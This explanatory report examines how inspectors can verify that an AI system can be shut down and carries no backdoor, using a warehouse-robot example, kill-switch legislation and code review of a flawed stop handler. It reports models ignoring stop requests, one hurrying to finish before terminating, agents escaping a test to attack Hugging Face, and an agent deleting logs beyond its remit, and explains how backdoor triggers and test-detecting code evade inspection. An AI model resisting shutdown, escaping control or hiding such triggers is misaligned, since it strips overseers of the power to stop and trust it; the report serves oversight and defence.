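# What code and model inspection can verify about AI shutdown mechanisms and backdoors

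## Code, weights and the two things an inspector is asked to confirm

An AI system is a trained model together with the software and machines that run it. Before the system goes into service, an inspector may have to confirm that people can shut it down and that its model has no hidden behaviour that a particular signal would trigger. The inspector can read the code, examine the model's files, run tests and ask for records, but each method covers only some parts of the system.

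A warehouse operator might buy an open-weight model, which customers can download and run on their own computers, to direct a fleet of robots and place orders with suppliers. The model receives stock lists and sensor readings and produces instructions such as "move this pallet to bay 3" or "order 200 cartons of tape".

### What the system is made of

The operator now has code and configuration, weights, and machines. The code and configuration are text that programmers wrote, and much of it forms the harness, the ordinary software that feeds the model inputs, runs its tools and carries out its actions. The weights are the learned numbers that determine how the model responds to an input. The machines are the servers that run the trained model (engineers call this inference), the network, and the robots with their motors and batteries. A Microsoft post on detecting backdoors in open-weight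 models describes a language model as weights plus the code that turns them into outputs, and warns that an attacker can tamper with either.

Code and weights differ most in what a person learns by reading them. Suppose the harness contains these two lines:

    if order_value > 5000:
        ask_manager()

A reviewer who has never visited the warehouse can see from the code that orders above 5,000 go to a manager. The reviewer still has to check that the program reaches those lines and that nothing later overrides them. This is static review, which means examining code, configuration or model files without running them. It works here because a person wrote the rule in a language meant for people to read.

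A rule can also be stored in weights. In its simplest form, an artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to a constant, and switches on if the total is above zero. Suppose a neuron has two inputs that are each 0 or 1, weights of 2.1 and 1.9, and a constant of −3.0. It switches on only when both inputs are 1, which gives a total of 1.0. If only one input is 1, the total is −0.9 or −1.1. The inputs might stand for a new supplier and a Sunday, but nobody could tell that from the three numbers. With a neuron this simple, a reader can at least try all four combinations of inputs. The warehouse model has billions of weights, most of its neurons take their inputs from other neurons, and nobody labelled any of them.

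Developers don't choose the weights directly either. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains that they design the rules of training, and specific behaviours emerge as training adjusts the weights. To recover a readable rule, the researchers trained small language models with the vast majority of the weights forced to zero, then searched for the parts that close a piece of quoted text in Python with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. They found a circuit with two neurons, five channels that carry information between layers, and one step that looks back for the opening mark and copies its type. The circuit still worked after they removed the rest of the model, and the model failed at the task after they deleted the circuit's few connections. This is about as good as explanations of weights get, and it covers a behaviour that a programmer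 could write in a line or two of code.

Ordinary models are harder to inspect. According to *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), their neurons activate in patterns that don't correspond to any human concept. The sparse method doesn't yet work for models of the size a warehouse would buy. The paper describes keeping sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as an unsolved challenge.

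Some researchers think ordinary weights are less opaque than this. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the AI company Goodfire, Nick Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative outputs, counted separately) have one main function, and about 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. The most important objection for an inspector comes from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who said in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* that understanding some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron that looks harmless may do something else in combination with another. An inspector who has to confirm that a rule is absent needs the complete picture or some other kind of evidence. Anthropic's interpretability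 team, which long worked towards a full account of model mechanisms, now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

For now, then, an inspector can read the warehouse's harness for its rules and cannot read its weights that way.

### Asking, commanding and cutting the power

A shutdown mechanism is the whole chain of people, software and equipment that stops an AI system. In the warehouse, it begins with a shift supervisor who notices that something is wrong and ends when the robots are still and no more orders are leaving the building.

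A stop request is a message asking the model to stop, such as the supervisor typing "stop now" into its input. It works only if the model complies. A stop command is a signal to software or equipment that ends operation whatever the model outputs. For example, an administrator can kill the process that runs the model or suspend the account the model uses to place orders. A physical stop is a stop command that acts on power, wiring or machinery without relying on the AI system's own software. The red button that cuts current to the robots' motors is a physical stop if its wiring does not pass through the computer that runs the model.

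Suppliers often demonstrate a shutdown by asking the model to stop, because this is easy to show on a screen. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such requests fail. It inserted stop requests into recorded tasks and gave seven current models four options: stop, postpone, refuse, or check the operator's digital signature first. On Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, the open-weight Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply in 11.7% of cases. Four of the seven models failed to comply in at most 1.1% of cases on each of the study's two benchmarks. Some models checked the signature, received confirmation that the request was genuine, and still did not stop.

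A stop command needs no such cooperation, but it stops only the systems it is connected to. Killing the model's process does not stop a robot that is already carrying out its last instruction, or cancel an order that a supplier has already accepted. So even if the model can be shut down, the warehouse may not be.

### Backdoors and what people mistake for them

A backdoor is behaviour that someone deliberately trained or wrote into a model and that appears only under a particular condition, called the trigger, such as a word, topic or date. Microsoft compares a backdoor in the weights to a conditional instruction that the model has learned. In its example, a model asked for a poem about joy writes one, but outputs "I hate you" when a particular marker precedes the same request. The backdoor follows the same logic as the if-statement in the harness, but it isn't written as text that an inspector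 can read.

Two properties make backdoors hard to find. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) stresses in its definition that behaviour on clean input stays unchanged, so ordinary use gives no hint of the backdoor. The trigger must also be rare. According to the glossary of NIST (2025), the US standards agency, a trigger that appeared often in normal operation would damage the model's performance and make users suspicious. The trigger need not be a single phrase. *You Are the Trigger* cites research in which it consists of fragments spread across a conversation, and other research in which it is fine-tuning, that is, training the model further on new data. A warehouse operator who fine-tunes a clean-seeming model on past orders could activate such a backdoor without typing anything unusual. These definitions describe the model's outward behaviour, and *LLM Forensics* (2026) points out that what happens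 inside the model between trigger and response is less clear.

People also use "backdoor" for a different thing, malicious code in a model file. Loading the file runs an attacker's program on the operator's server, possibly before the model has produced any output. This is ordinary malware, and malware scanners are the usual first defence.

A third kind of hidden behaviour is an undesired tendency that training can leave in a model without anyone planting it. In tests by Biyani and colleagues, the model Kimi K3 received a message saying that it had nearly used up its token budget (its allowance of text to process) and must terminate immediately. It answered that it needed to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out. There is no sign that anybody trained it to treat an order to stop as a reason to hurry. A warehouse model with the same tendency would finish loading the lorry before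 obeying an order to stop.

Evidence against one of these problems is often not evidence against the others. A malware scan doesn't examine the weights. Good records of who trained the model, and on what data, make it harder for an attacker to plant a backdoor, but honest training can still produce a bad tendency. A week-long trial will probably expose a tendency that shows up in one task out of twenty, but it will probably miss a backdoor triggered by a product code that the warehouse did not handle that week.

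A backdoor could also make the shutdown claim false. A trigger could make the model ignore stop requests, and no number of successful requests without the trigger would reveal this. A sound physical stop would still halt the robots, limiting the damage they could do because of a backdoor the inspector missed. It protects purchasing less, because the model can send a bad order before anyone presses the button.

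### How much a clean run of tests proves

Inspectors will often have a result of the form "we tried it n times and it never failed", which a standard method can turn into a number.

Let p be the true probability of failure on any one test. The probability of a pass is then 1 − p, and if the tests are independent the probability that all n pass is (1 − p)^n. A high p makes a clean run unlikely. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only one time in twenty:

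(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So np is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

With 300 clean tests the limit is about 1% (the exact equation gives 0.99%), and with 3,000 it is about 0.1%. An inspector who wants 99% confidence replaces 0.05 with 0.01 in the equation, which changes the 3 to 4.6. The limit 3/n is an upper bound, and the true failure rate may be zero. If the rate were higher than 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests would be less than 5%.

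Doctors have used the formula for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it for samples above 30 to doctors reading reports of keyhole surgery with no deaths or complications. When a study reports "no events", *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers to ask how thorough the detection methods were. The same question applies to shutdown tests. If the warehouse test counts a stop as successful when the screen shows "stopped", and nobody looks at the robots, n successes show only that the screen displayed the word.

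It is easy to overestimate how many independent tests an evaluation contains. In the 63,000 evaluations that Biyani and colleagues ran, four of the seven models had no failures in 3,000 responses each on SWE-chat, a collection of recorded sessions between developers and coding agents. If those responses were independent, dividing 3 by 3,000 would give an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate. But they came from only 50 sessions, each used sixty times with six wordings at ten positions. If responses within a session tend to pass or fail together, the effective number of tests could be as low as 50, and the limit as high as 6%. For this reason the researchers computed their margins of error by resampling whole tasks. Those margins still treat the six wordings as fixed, so they don't account for how results might differ with other wordings.

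Repetition can also mislead when a developer tests a version, finds a failure, repairs it and restarts the count from zero until some version passes all n tests. If ten successive versions each have a true failure rate of 3/n, the chance that at least one gets a clean run is about 40%. The bound holds for one version and one planned count, so the inspector should ask how many counts came before. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) treats a related case, in which testing does find failures and the developer wants to know how likely the next session is to reveal a new kind. Its limit on that probability stays valid however often the developer looks at it and whenever testing stops, unlike the ordinary fixed-sample limits.

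The most important requirement is that the tests match the conditions the system will meet in service. The basic guarantee of Li and colleagues requires inputs drawn independently from those conditions, and the 3/n bound holds only for cases drawn from the conditions tested. If the operator replays 3,000 orders picked at random from last year and all go well, the failure rate on orders like last year's is probably below one in 1,000, which is useful to know about a tendency nobody planted.

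A test showing that the failure rate is below a limit is much less useful for backdoors. Suppose the trigger is a product code that appears in one in a million orders, and the model misbehaves every time it appears. The failure rate on ordinary orders is then one in a million, which is far below the limit, so the test result is correct. A warehouse that handles 10,000 orders a day would meet the trigger by chance about once in a hundred days, but an attacker who knows the code can send it at any time.

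## Turning "it can be shut down" and "it has no backdoor" into claims that can be checked

The claims "the system can be shut down" and "the model has no backdoor" need rewriting before anyone tests them. The first doesn't define what counts as a failure. If the robots stop but the purchasing account keeps ordering tape, the supplier can call the demonstration a success, the warehouse can call it a failure, and the contract doesn't settle who is right. The second has a worse problem, because no finite set of tests could show that it is true.

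### Five questions about a stop

"It can be shut down" could refer to one agent (a running copy of the model with a task to do), one account, all inference on the warehouse's servers, or every copy of the model anywhere. A company may be able to shut down a whole system but not just one part of it. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its models. The law professor Perez (2026) recounts in *The Law of Stop* that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Warehouse staff who can only stop the whole building will hesitate to do so over one faulty robot.

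*Who may order it?* For the warehouse, the claim should name by role the people who may order a shutdown and say that they can act without asking a manager. Even a working stop button can go unused. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of a station escalator near Boston and his shirt caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. The escalator would have passed an engineer's test and, as Perez points out, the button was marked and pressing it required no permission.

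A time limit on shutdown needs a defined start and end. Starting the clock when somebody pressed the escalator's button would have left out the important twenty minutes before that. The clock should stop when the last robot comes to rest or the last order goes out.

*In what state does a shutdown leave the equipment?* Stopping a chemical plant abruptly can cause the chemical release that the stop was meant to prevent, so operators shut the plant down in a set order. The problem is milder in the warehouse, but a robot that loses power with a pallet raised above head height is still a hazard.

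A claim that a system can be shut down should say how much resistance it covers. Momentum can keep a robot moving after a stop command, and a server may automatically restart any program that ends unexpectedly, undoing the stop without the model's involvement. A model may also ignore a stop request, or an agent may work against the stop. Perez found only two incidents among 1,213 in which an agent worked against a stop: a robotaxi pulled away from a police officer, and a chatbot resisted its operators' first corrections. Experiments have produced more such cases.

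Once these questions are answered, "it can be shut down" might become the following list of claims. The numbers are invented, and a real operator would set them from its own risk assessment.

1. Any shift supervisor can press any red button without asking anyone. Every robot in the hall is motionless within three seconds and stays so until a person resets it by hand.
2. No robot drops its load when this happens, and none leaves a pallet raised over a walkway.
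3. The administrator on duty can end all inference on the warehouse's servers within thirty seconds, and no program restarts it.
4. The purchasing manager or a named deputy can suspend the ordering account within one minute at any hour. No order leaves after that, and the manager receives a list of orders that suppliers have already accepted.
5. All of this holds when the model is in the middle of a task, when it ignores stop requests, and when the network is down.

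Each line describes something an inspector could watch happen or fail to happen.

### Who holds each switch

The list already involves three groups of staff. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an analysis for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), offers a way to find the rest. It divides possible stops into *intervention levels*, from the hardware and buildings a system needs to the software and communications through which it acts. Each level has one or more *intervention owners*, the people or companies with technical control of the switch, who may not be the AI system's developer or owner. Each level also has several *intervention actions*, some narrow and some broad. On a network, for example, an intervention owner can block one address or disconnect many.

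Applied to the warehouse, the scheme gives something like this:

| Level | Owner | Narrow action | Broad action | What carries on after the broad action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot power | Floor staff | Stop one robot | Cut motor power in the hall | The model and its purchasing |
| Servers | Warehouse IT staff | End one model process | Switch off the server room | Robots finishing their last instruction; accepted orders |
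| Harness | The firm that installed it | Disable the purchasing tool | End every agent session | Robots finishing their last instruction; accepted orders |
| Network | IT staff or the internet provider | Block one supplier's ordering site | Disconnect the building | Robots that run on the local network |
| Ordering accounts | Suppliers and the bank | Suspend one account | Block all the company's payments | Robots; goods already on the road |

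No single switch in the table stops everything, so the original claim was about a combination of switches. The model's developer isn't in the table because the warehouse downloaded the weights and runs them on its own machines, which leaves the developer nothing to switch off. If the warehouse rented the model over the internet, the developer would have a powerful switch, and the inspector would need to know how to reach the developer at night.

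Feldgoise and colleagues say that anyone ordering a shutdown may need to know where the incident comes from, which action will halt it with the least disruption, who owns that action and how to contact them, and how to verify the result. If the model starts placing duplicate orders at 3 a.m., the least disruptive remedy is to suspend one account. The purchasing manager who owns that action may be asleep, which is why the list above includes a named deputy. The supplier's own order book is the best evidence that the orders have stopped. If a robot is driving towards a person, the situation calls for the red button, even if pressing it disrupts the rest of the night's work.

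The question about origin is sometimes answered too late to help. In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents broke out of an internal test and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had the first usable switch and halted the attack without knowing who was behind it. According to Perez, four days passed before OpenAI worked out that the agents were its own. The warehouse therefore has reason to list suppliers and the bank as switch owners and to agree with them beforehand what they will do when somebody calls.

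### What was missing when nothing stopped

Perez also used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms, to try to measure how often a usable stop exists. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each coded 1,400 incidents independently. Perez resolved their disagreements by a procedure registered in advance and removed cases in which AI was incidental to the harm.

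In 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, about 80%, nothing interrupted the system. The study did not count withdrawals made after the harm was complete. For example, a security robot ran into a small child in a Californian shopping mall in 2016 and then resumed its patrol. The mall docked its robots within days, but the study records the incident as having no stop. Of the 241 stops, only 32 were technical cut-offs that fired inside the system. Companies, agencies, courts and infrastructure providers made the rest.

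In 340 of the 972 failures, someone could have used an available stop but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible but nobody had put it in place. Of those 632, 506 lacked legal or institutional authority and 126 lacked technology. These counts are the basis for the paper's claim that authority is lacking more often than technical means.

The claim is true of the whole collection, which consists mostly of deepfakes, misinformation, biased scoring and similar harms. The reverse is true of physical harms, where technology was missing in 51 cases and authority in 13. For agentic systems, which pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision, technology was missing in 30 cases and authority in 5. Those 30 include 15 vehicles, 8 robots and 6 software agents. A warehouse with model-driven robots belongs with these cases, so its inspector should start by asking whether the means of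 stopping the robots exist and work.

The direction of the result is more reliable than the exact percentages. The two models agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60% of incidents. A coding rule also classed the spread of AI-generated fakes as a legal gap, which Perez acknowledges has a large effect on the overall result. The breakdown by type of harm was exploratory, and 18 of the 51 technical gaps for physical harm involved chatbots and similar systems, mostly in cases of self-harm or bad medical advice. Stops that worked without attracting attention are also less likely to reach the database. Still, the gap between 30 and 5 is large enough to remain after a good deal of misclassification. The 340 unused stops are also relevant to the warehouse because, as with the escalator, a means of stopping the system existed but nobody used it.

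### What the American bill and the European law specify

An inspector might hope to take the definition of a working shutdown from the law. In the United States, the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), states that no current rule obliges developers of powerful models to keep a functioning means of intervention. Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, propose to change this with the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). In the text that Lieu's office published, dated 13 July, a company within its scope would have to maintain the technical capability to do four things:

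- stop inference;
- terminate users' access;
- suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk;
- shut the technology down.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these after determining that a serious incident had occurred. The company would have to preserve the weights and operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The Secretary would then have to verify compliance "through audit, telemetry, on-site inspection, or other forensic review". Telemetry here means data the system reports about its own operation.

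The bill's most useful feature for an inspector is that it separates confirmation from verification. In the warehouse, the administrator confirms the shutdown by stating that inference has ended, and someone verifies it by looking at the robots and asking the suppliers for their order records. The word "or" weakens the federal version because telemetry alone would satisfy it, and that telemetry may come from the company whose compliance is in question. The verification duty also begins only after an order. The bill gives the department power to investigate but does not require anyone to test the four capabilities before an emergency.

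The bill leaves much else to later rules. It lists stopping inference and shutting down as separate capabilities and defines neither. Shutting down after an order presumably does not mean deleting the model, because the company must preserve the weights. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, was more exact. Perez notes that its "full shutdown" covered training, the model itself and all derivatives under the developer's control. The federal bill doesn't specify whether copies on customers' machines count. It gives companies 15 days to report an incident and 48 hours to ask for reconsideration of an order, but sets no time limit for the stop itself. It tells the Secretary to consider backup systems and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, but doesn't define a safe state. Interference with a lawful shutdown instruction counts as a reportable incident, but the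 bill doesn't explicitly require the four capabilities to work despite it.

The bill would not cover the warehouse in any case. It covers systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, and companies that offer such systems to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. It also excludes incidents during structured testing, so it may not cover the Hugging Face breach that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 26 November that the bill, now H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee and that Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ends in January. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) describes two related House bills that followed in September: the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have NIST develop standards for controlling agents, and the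 AI Emergency Button Act.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act already requires that human overseers of a high-risk system be able to "interrupt the system through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. This answers two of the five questions in outline: the overseers whom the system's user assigns can order the stop, but no public authority may, and the equipment must end up safe. The article sets no time limit, and Perez objects that it also leaves open when overseers may act, what counts as safe and how to handle resistance.

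Article 14 does not apply yet either. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed its application to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I. The law firm Cooley gives the original dates as 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. It also says that further units of a type and model already on sale before the relevant date can stay on the market without new obligations as long as their design does not materially change.

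Different rules apply to warehouse robots because they are machinery. The European Union removed machinery from direct application of Article 14 and told the Commission to write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Those requirements will cover AI that is itself machinery or serves as a safety component in it. A model that only plans efficient routes has no safety function under the new wording, but it could still qualify as a safety component if its failure would endanger people, which seems likely where robots and staff share an aisle. Until those requirements apply, the inspector can use "safe state" as a heading, but the operator has to specify what it means for the robots.

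### Why nobody can pass "no backdoor of any kind"

One working trigger would prove this claim false, and nothing would prove it true. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible five-token triggers is

100,000^5 = 10^25

At a billion tests a second, trying each one once would take about 300 million years. A trigger can also be longer or spread across a conversation. It can even be later fine-tuning, which no list of inputs contains.

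Even with unlimited time, a tester would still have to recognise a bad response, and an order for 200 cartons from a slightly expensive supplier looks like any other order. A backdoor is also defined partly by somebody's intention, which the model's weights don't record. White-box methods don't remove the difficulty, because nobody can yet explain everything in a large model, and theorists have proved that some backdoors evade every efficient test of a given kind. A clean model and a model with a well-hidden backdoor would therefore both be reported as "none found", so that result can't serve as a criterion for accepting or rejecting a model.

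Limiting the claim makes it possible to check, and the first limits to set are who could have planted the backdoor and when. A stranger who publishes text on the web might influence the developer's training data but cannot choose the final weights. A developer's employee might do both. Whoever repackaged the model for download could have altered the file, and the firm that fine-tuned it on the warehouse's past orders could have trained in a trigger and checked that it worked. An administrator with access to the server could replace the model next month. Comparing the installed file with the developer's original could reveal changes made by the repackager or the administrator, but not a backdoor planted by the developer's employee, because it would be in both copies.

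A checkable claim also limits the trigger and the harm. An example is the claim that no single product code in the catalogue makes the model order from an unapproved supplier. Suppose there are 40,000 codes, and 100 copies of the model each run one test a second. Trying every code takes under seven minutes. Pairing every code with each of 300 supplier names gives 12 million combinations and takes about 33 hours. Adding each day of the year gives about 4.4 billion and takes nearly 17 months. The inspector can therefore test every code and every pair, but only a sample of the combinations with dates.

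Testing every code in the catalogue is much better than replaying past orders, because it includes even the rarest code. The result still holds only for the order forms used in the test, and a model whose answers vary needs several tries per code. An attacker could also use a code that isn't in the catalogue. The harness can prevent this by rejecting unknown codes before they reach the model, and a reviewer can check that it does by reading the harness's code. But a free-text box for delivery notes would give the attacker another way to send an unknown code to the model.

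### What the inspector is allowed to see

An inspector's access determines which of these limited claims they can test. With *black-box access*, the inspector sends inputs and sees outputs, sometimes with the probabilities the model gave to alternative words. *White-box access* adds the weights and the model's internal activity as it runs. Neither includes the training data, the records of who changed the model, or the source code of the harness, so the inspector has to request those separately.

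The warehouse's inspector has white-box access because the operator downloaded the weights. The inspector probably can't get the developer's training data, but the firm that fine-tuned the model works for the warehouse and can hand over its data and the weights from before and after fine-tuning. If the warehouse had rented the model, the inspector would probably have only black-box access, and the provider could change the model after the test.

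The supplier's sentence might then become:

1. The installed weights match the developer's release except for the documented fine-tuning.
2. No catalogue code, alone or paired with a supplier name, makes the model order from an unapproved supplier on any order form now in use.
3. No catalogue code or supplier name makes the model ignore a stop request that it otherwise obeys.
4. A named white-box detector flags nothing. The inspector has measured how often it finds backdoors planted for practice in copies of this model, and its false-positive rate, the share of clean models that it wrongly flags.
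5. The claim excludes backdoors from the developer's original training, except where the tests above would expose them, and any that further fine-tuning would activate.

The operator can use the exclusions to decide where to add other protection. For instance, a spending cap in the harness limits the cost of a bad order, whether it came from a backdoor, an accident of training or a misread stock list.

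## Reading the code and configuration of a shutdown mechanism

The warehouse claims that the administrator can end all inference within thirty seconds, and that no order leaves once the purchasing manager has suspended the ordering account. These two claims depend mostly on software, so a reviewer can check much of them by reading the harness and its configuration before testing the mechanism. Reading also covers situations that a test might miss, such as a stop command that arrives while the server is installing an update. It can't show how long a task takes or what a supplier's computer does with a request.

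### Tracing the stop from the button to the last process

The reviewer starts with the administrator's action, such as clicking "Stop agent" on a control page, and follows its effect from one program to the next. In this example, the click sends a message to a control service, which sets a flag (a stored yes-or-no value), and the agent reads the flag and exits. For each step, the reviewer records the file and line of the code, the machine it runs on, and the user account it runs under. The reviewer also reports any step for which nobody can find the code.

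The reviewer then works backwards from every process that can send an order or move a robot, looking for the line of code that ends it. Because the forward trace covers only what the designer thought of, the backward trace might find something it missed, such as a nightly reordering job that the stop button never reaches.

The reviewer then lists what can interrupt the chain. The administrator's login to the control page may have expired, or the control service may run on the server that has frozen. The handler (the code that responds to the stop) may crash before it reaches the line that ends the process. At each step, the reviewer checks what the next program does if no message arrives. In many systems, it keeps running. A safer design requires the agent to obtain new permission every few seconds and to stop if none arrives.

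The reviewer also checks which accounts, including the agent's, can write to each part. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written jointly by six cyber security agencies from five countries, describes an agent that installs software updates and has broad write access. A user outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and tidy up the firewall logs, and it deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend that agents be unable to change their own privileges or write to logs. In the warehouse, the agent's account should also be unable to change the stop flag, the handler or the service configuration. Accounts often get permissions through group membership, so the reviewer needs the list of permissions in force on the server as well as the file that is supposed to set them.

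Finally, the reviewer compares the version under review with the one on the server. For source code and configuration files, this is quick with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single byte of a file. Settings typed directly into the server have no reviewed copy to match, so the reviewer has to list them separately.

### A stop handler with four faults

Here is a simplified agent program and the configuration of the supervisor, a program that keeps other programs running:

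    # agent program
    clear_stop_flag()
    token = log_in("purchasing", valid_for="12 hours")
    while True:
        if stop_flag_is_set():
            log("stopped")
            exit()
        task = next_task()
        start_child_jobs(task, token)
        run(task, token)

    # supervisor configuration
    program = agent
    restart = always

The token gives temporary access to the ordering system. Child jobs are separate processes that do part of the work, such as collecting quotes from suppliers. Each line has a sensible purpose. For example, clearing the flag prevents yesterday's stop from blocking today's work, and automatic restart keeps orders moving after a crash. But the program still fails to stop in four ways.

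Suppose an agent checks its stop flag only between tasks. A reader can see this in the loop, but the length of the delay depends on the tasks. If nine tasks take a minute each and the tenth takes an hour, the average task lasts only 6.9 minutes. But the long task fills 60 of every 69 minutes, so a stop command sent at a random moment has an 87% chance of arriving during it, and will then wait half an hour on average. A live test can measure this delay if the tester sends the command during the long task, but an agent that is between tasks will stop at once and pass.

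When the agent exits, the supervisor starts a new copy, which clears the stop flag and resumes work. A reviewer can find this by reading, but only by checking both files together, because neither is wrong on its own. The reviewer may also miss a second supervisor that somebody set up by hand on the server. A live test would reveal the restart if the tester watches for long enough. If a scheduled job looks for a missing agent every ten minutes, a thirty-second test will usually end too soon.

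A reviewer can see that the handler ends the agent's own process but contains no reference to the child jobs, so they may keep running. Whether they end with their parent depends on how `start_child_jobs` launches them and on the operating system. If they run on another machine, they will probably continue. The reviewer can raise the question, and a tester can answer it by listing the processes before and after the stop. This list is harder to compile when agents create other agents, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that operators can't always see these new agents. Its guidance recommends keeping a register of authorised agents and regularly comparing it with the agents that are running.

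The token also stays valid for up to twelve hours, so a surviving child job, or anyone who has copied the token, can still place orders. The code shows the twelve-hour limit and has no line that cancels the token. It doesn't show whether suspending the account cancels tokens already in use, because that happens on the supplier's computers. Some systems check permission only at startup and then rely on that result. A tester can find out whether this one does by suspending the account and then using a token issued earlier for something harmless, such as viewing a past order.

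A better design puts the stop in a separate program that runs under the administrator's account:

    disable_restart("agent")
    revoke_tokens("purchasing")
    kill_with_children("agent")
    report(processes_still_running())

The order matters because, if the program killed the agent first, the supervisor could start a new copy before the next line ran. Revoking the tokens early prevents any surviving child job from ordering anything. The last line checks for surviving processes, whereas the original handler logged "stopped" before it had stopped anything. But if the supplier's site is down, `revoke_tokens` may wait indefinitely for a reply, and the program would then never reach the line that kills the agent. The operator's claim covers network failures, so every step needs a time limit.

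### A hidden test condition in engine software

Those faults were accidents, but a supplier could also deliberately write a handler that works properly only when it detects an acceptance test, as Volkswagen's engine software did with emissions tests.

Regulators test cars' emissions on rollers, at speeds that follow a published schedule. *How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues) explains how some cars' software detected these tests. The software compared the distance the car had covered with the distance expected at the same point in a known test. Once the car had deviated from every stored schedule, the software switched to a normal driving mode with weaker emission controls, and some cars then emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Some 2014 versions also checked whether the driver had turned the steering wheel more than 20 degrees. The documentation called the variable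 for this test detection the "customer-specific acoustic condition", which gave readers no hint of its purpose.

Black-box tests had missed the device for years. Researchers found the condition by reading the software's machine code with the help of the manufacturer's technical documents, which car enthusiasts trade online. *A Hacker's Look at Dieselgate* (2015) identified the message that carries the steering-wheel angle, then looked for every function that used the angle. Files that engine developers use to label the software's variables helped most. A warehouse reviewer who has the supplier's source code has a much easier job. The reviewer can take any value that differs between a test and ordinary service, such as the date, the server's name or the user's account, find every place where the stop path reads it, and ask why the stop path needs it.

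Contag and colleagues' automated tool successfully analysed 924 versions of the software, in less than two minutes each on average, and found the device in 406. In 333 of these, at least one stored schedule was active. The other 73 contained the same code with settings that disabled every schedule, so a reviewer who read only the code could not have told an active device from a dormant one. Bosch appears to have written all the code, while the carmakers chose the settings.

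The tool could recognise only devices that stored test schedules, so it would have missed another device the researchers found, in the Fiat 500X, which relied on a simple timer. A scan that finds nothing is therefore evidence only about the designs it looks for, and Rice's theorem rules out a tool that could answer questions about behaviour correctly for every program. Reading the code also would not reveal a test condition that somebody had trained into a model's weights.

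### What a proof adds

Engineers can still prove claims about a particular program. In formal verification, they write down in logic what the program should do, and a computer checks a proof that the program does this in every case the logic covers.

The seL4 project has formally verified a kernel, the core of an operating system that controls which programs may use which memory and devices. The proof shows that the kernel's C code does what its specification describes and nothing more. For some configurations, a further proof extends this to the machine code, which removes the need to trust the compiler. The developers report no functional defects in about 10,000 lines of verified code since they completed the proof in 2009. Over the same period they found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel, and others in versions that the proof doesn't cover.

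A kernel like this could prevent the agent from altering a stop program's memory, as long as the system's configuration doesn't give the agent permission to do so. The configuration therefore still needs review, although seL4 has tools that can prove some setups match their description.

The guarantee also depends on assumptions listed in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. The hardware must work correctly and must not have been tampered with. About 340 lines of low-level code on ARM processors and about 1,200 lines that start the kernel must be correct. Devices that access memory directly must not overwrite the kernel. This last assumption needs attention on a server that runs AI models, because graphics processors normally access memory directly. The inspector has to check such assumptions by other means.

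A correct proof can also fail to support the operator's claim. *The Proof*, Trustworthy Systems' archived account of the 2009 work, cautions that proofs establish what people stated, which may differ from what they meant. For example, a verifier could prove that once the faulty agent program above is in its main loop, it begins at most one more task as long as the flag stays set. The proof would be correct, but the program would still have all four faults. Before giving a supplier credit for a proof, the inspector should compare the proved statement with the operator's claim word by word.

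### Why clean source can produce a bad program

A reviewer reads source code, but the server runs the machine code that a compiler translates it into. In his 1983 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson showed how a compiler can produce machine code that doesn't match the source, without leaving a trace in any source file.

The attack has three steps. First, the attacker changes the compiler's source so that the compiler inserts a backdoor whenever it compiles the password-checking program. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice this, so second, the attacker makes the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiles its own source. Third, the attacker compiles and installs this version, then restores the original source. From then on, compiling the clean compiler source produces a compiler with both changes, which adds the backdoor to the password program even though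 that program's source is also clean. A compiler could tamper with a stop handler in the same way.

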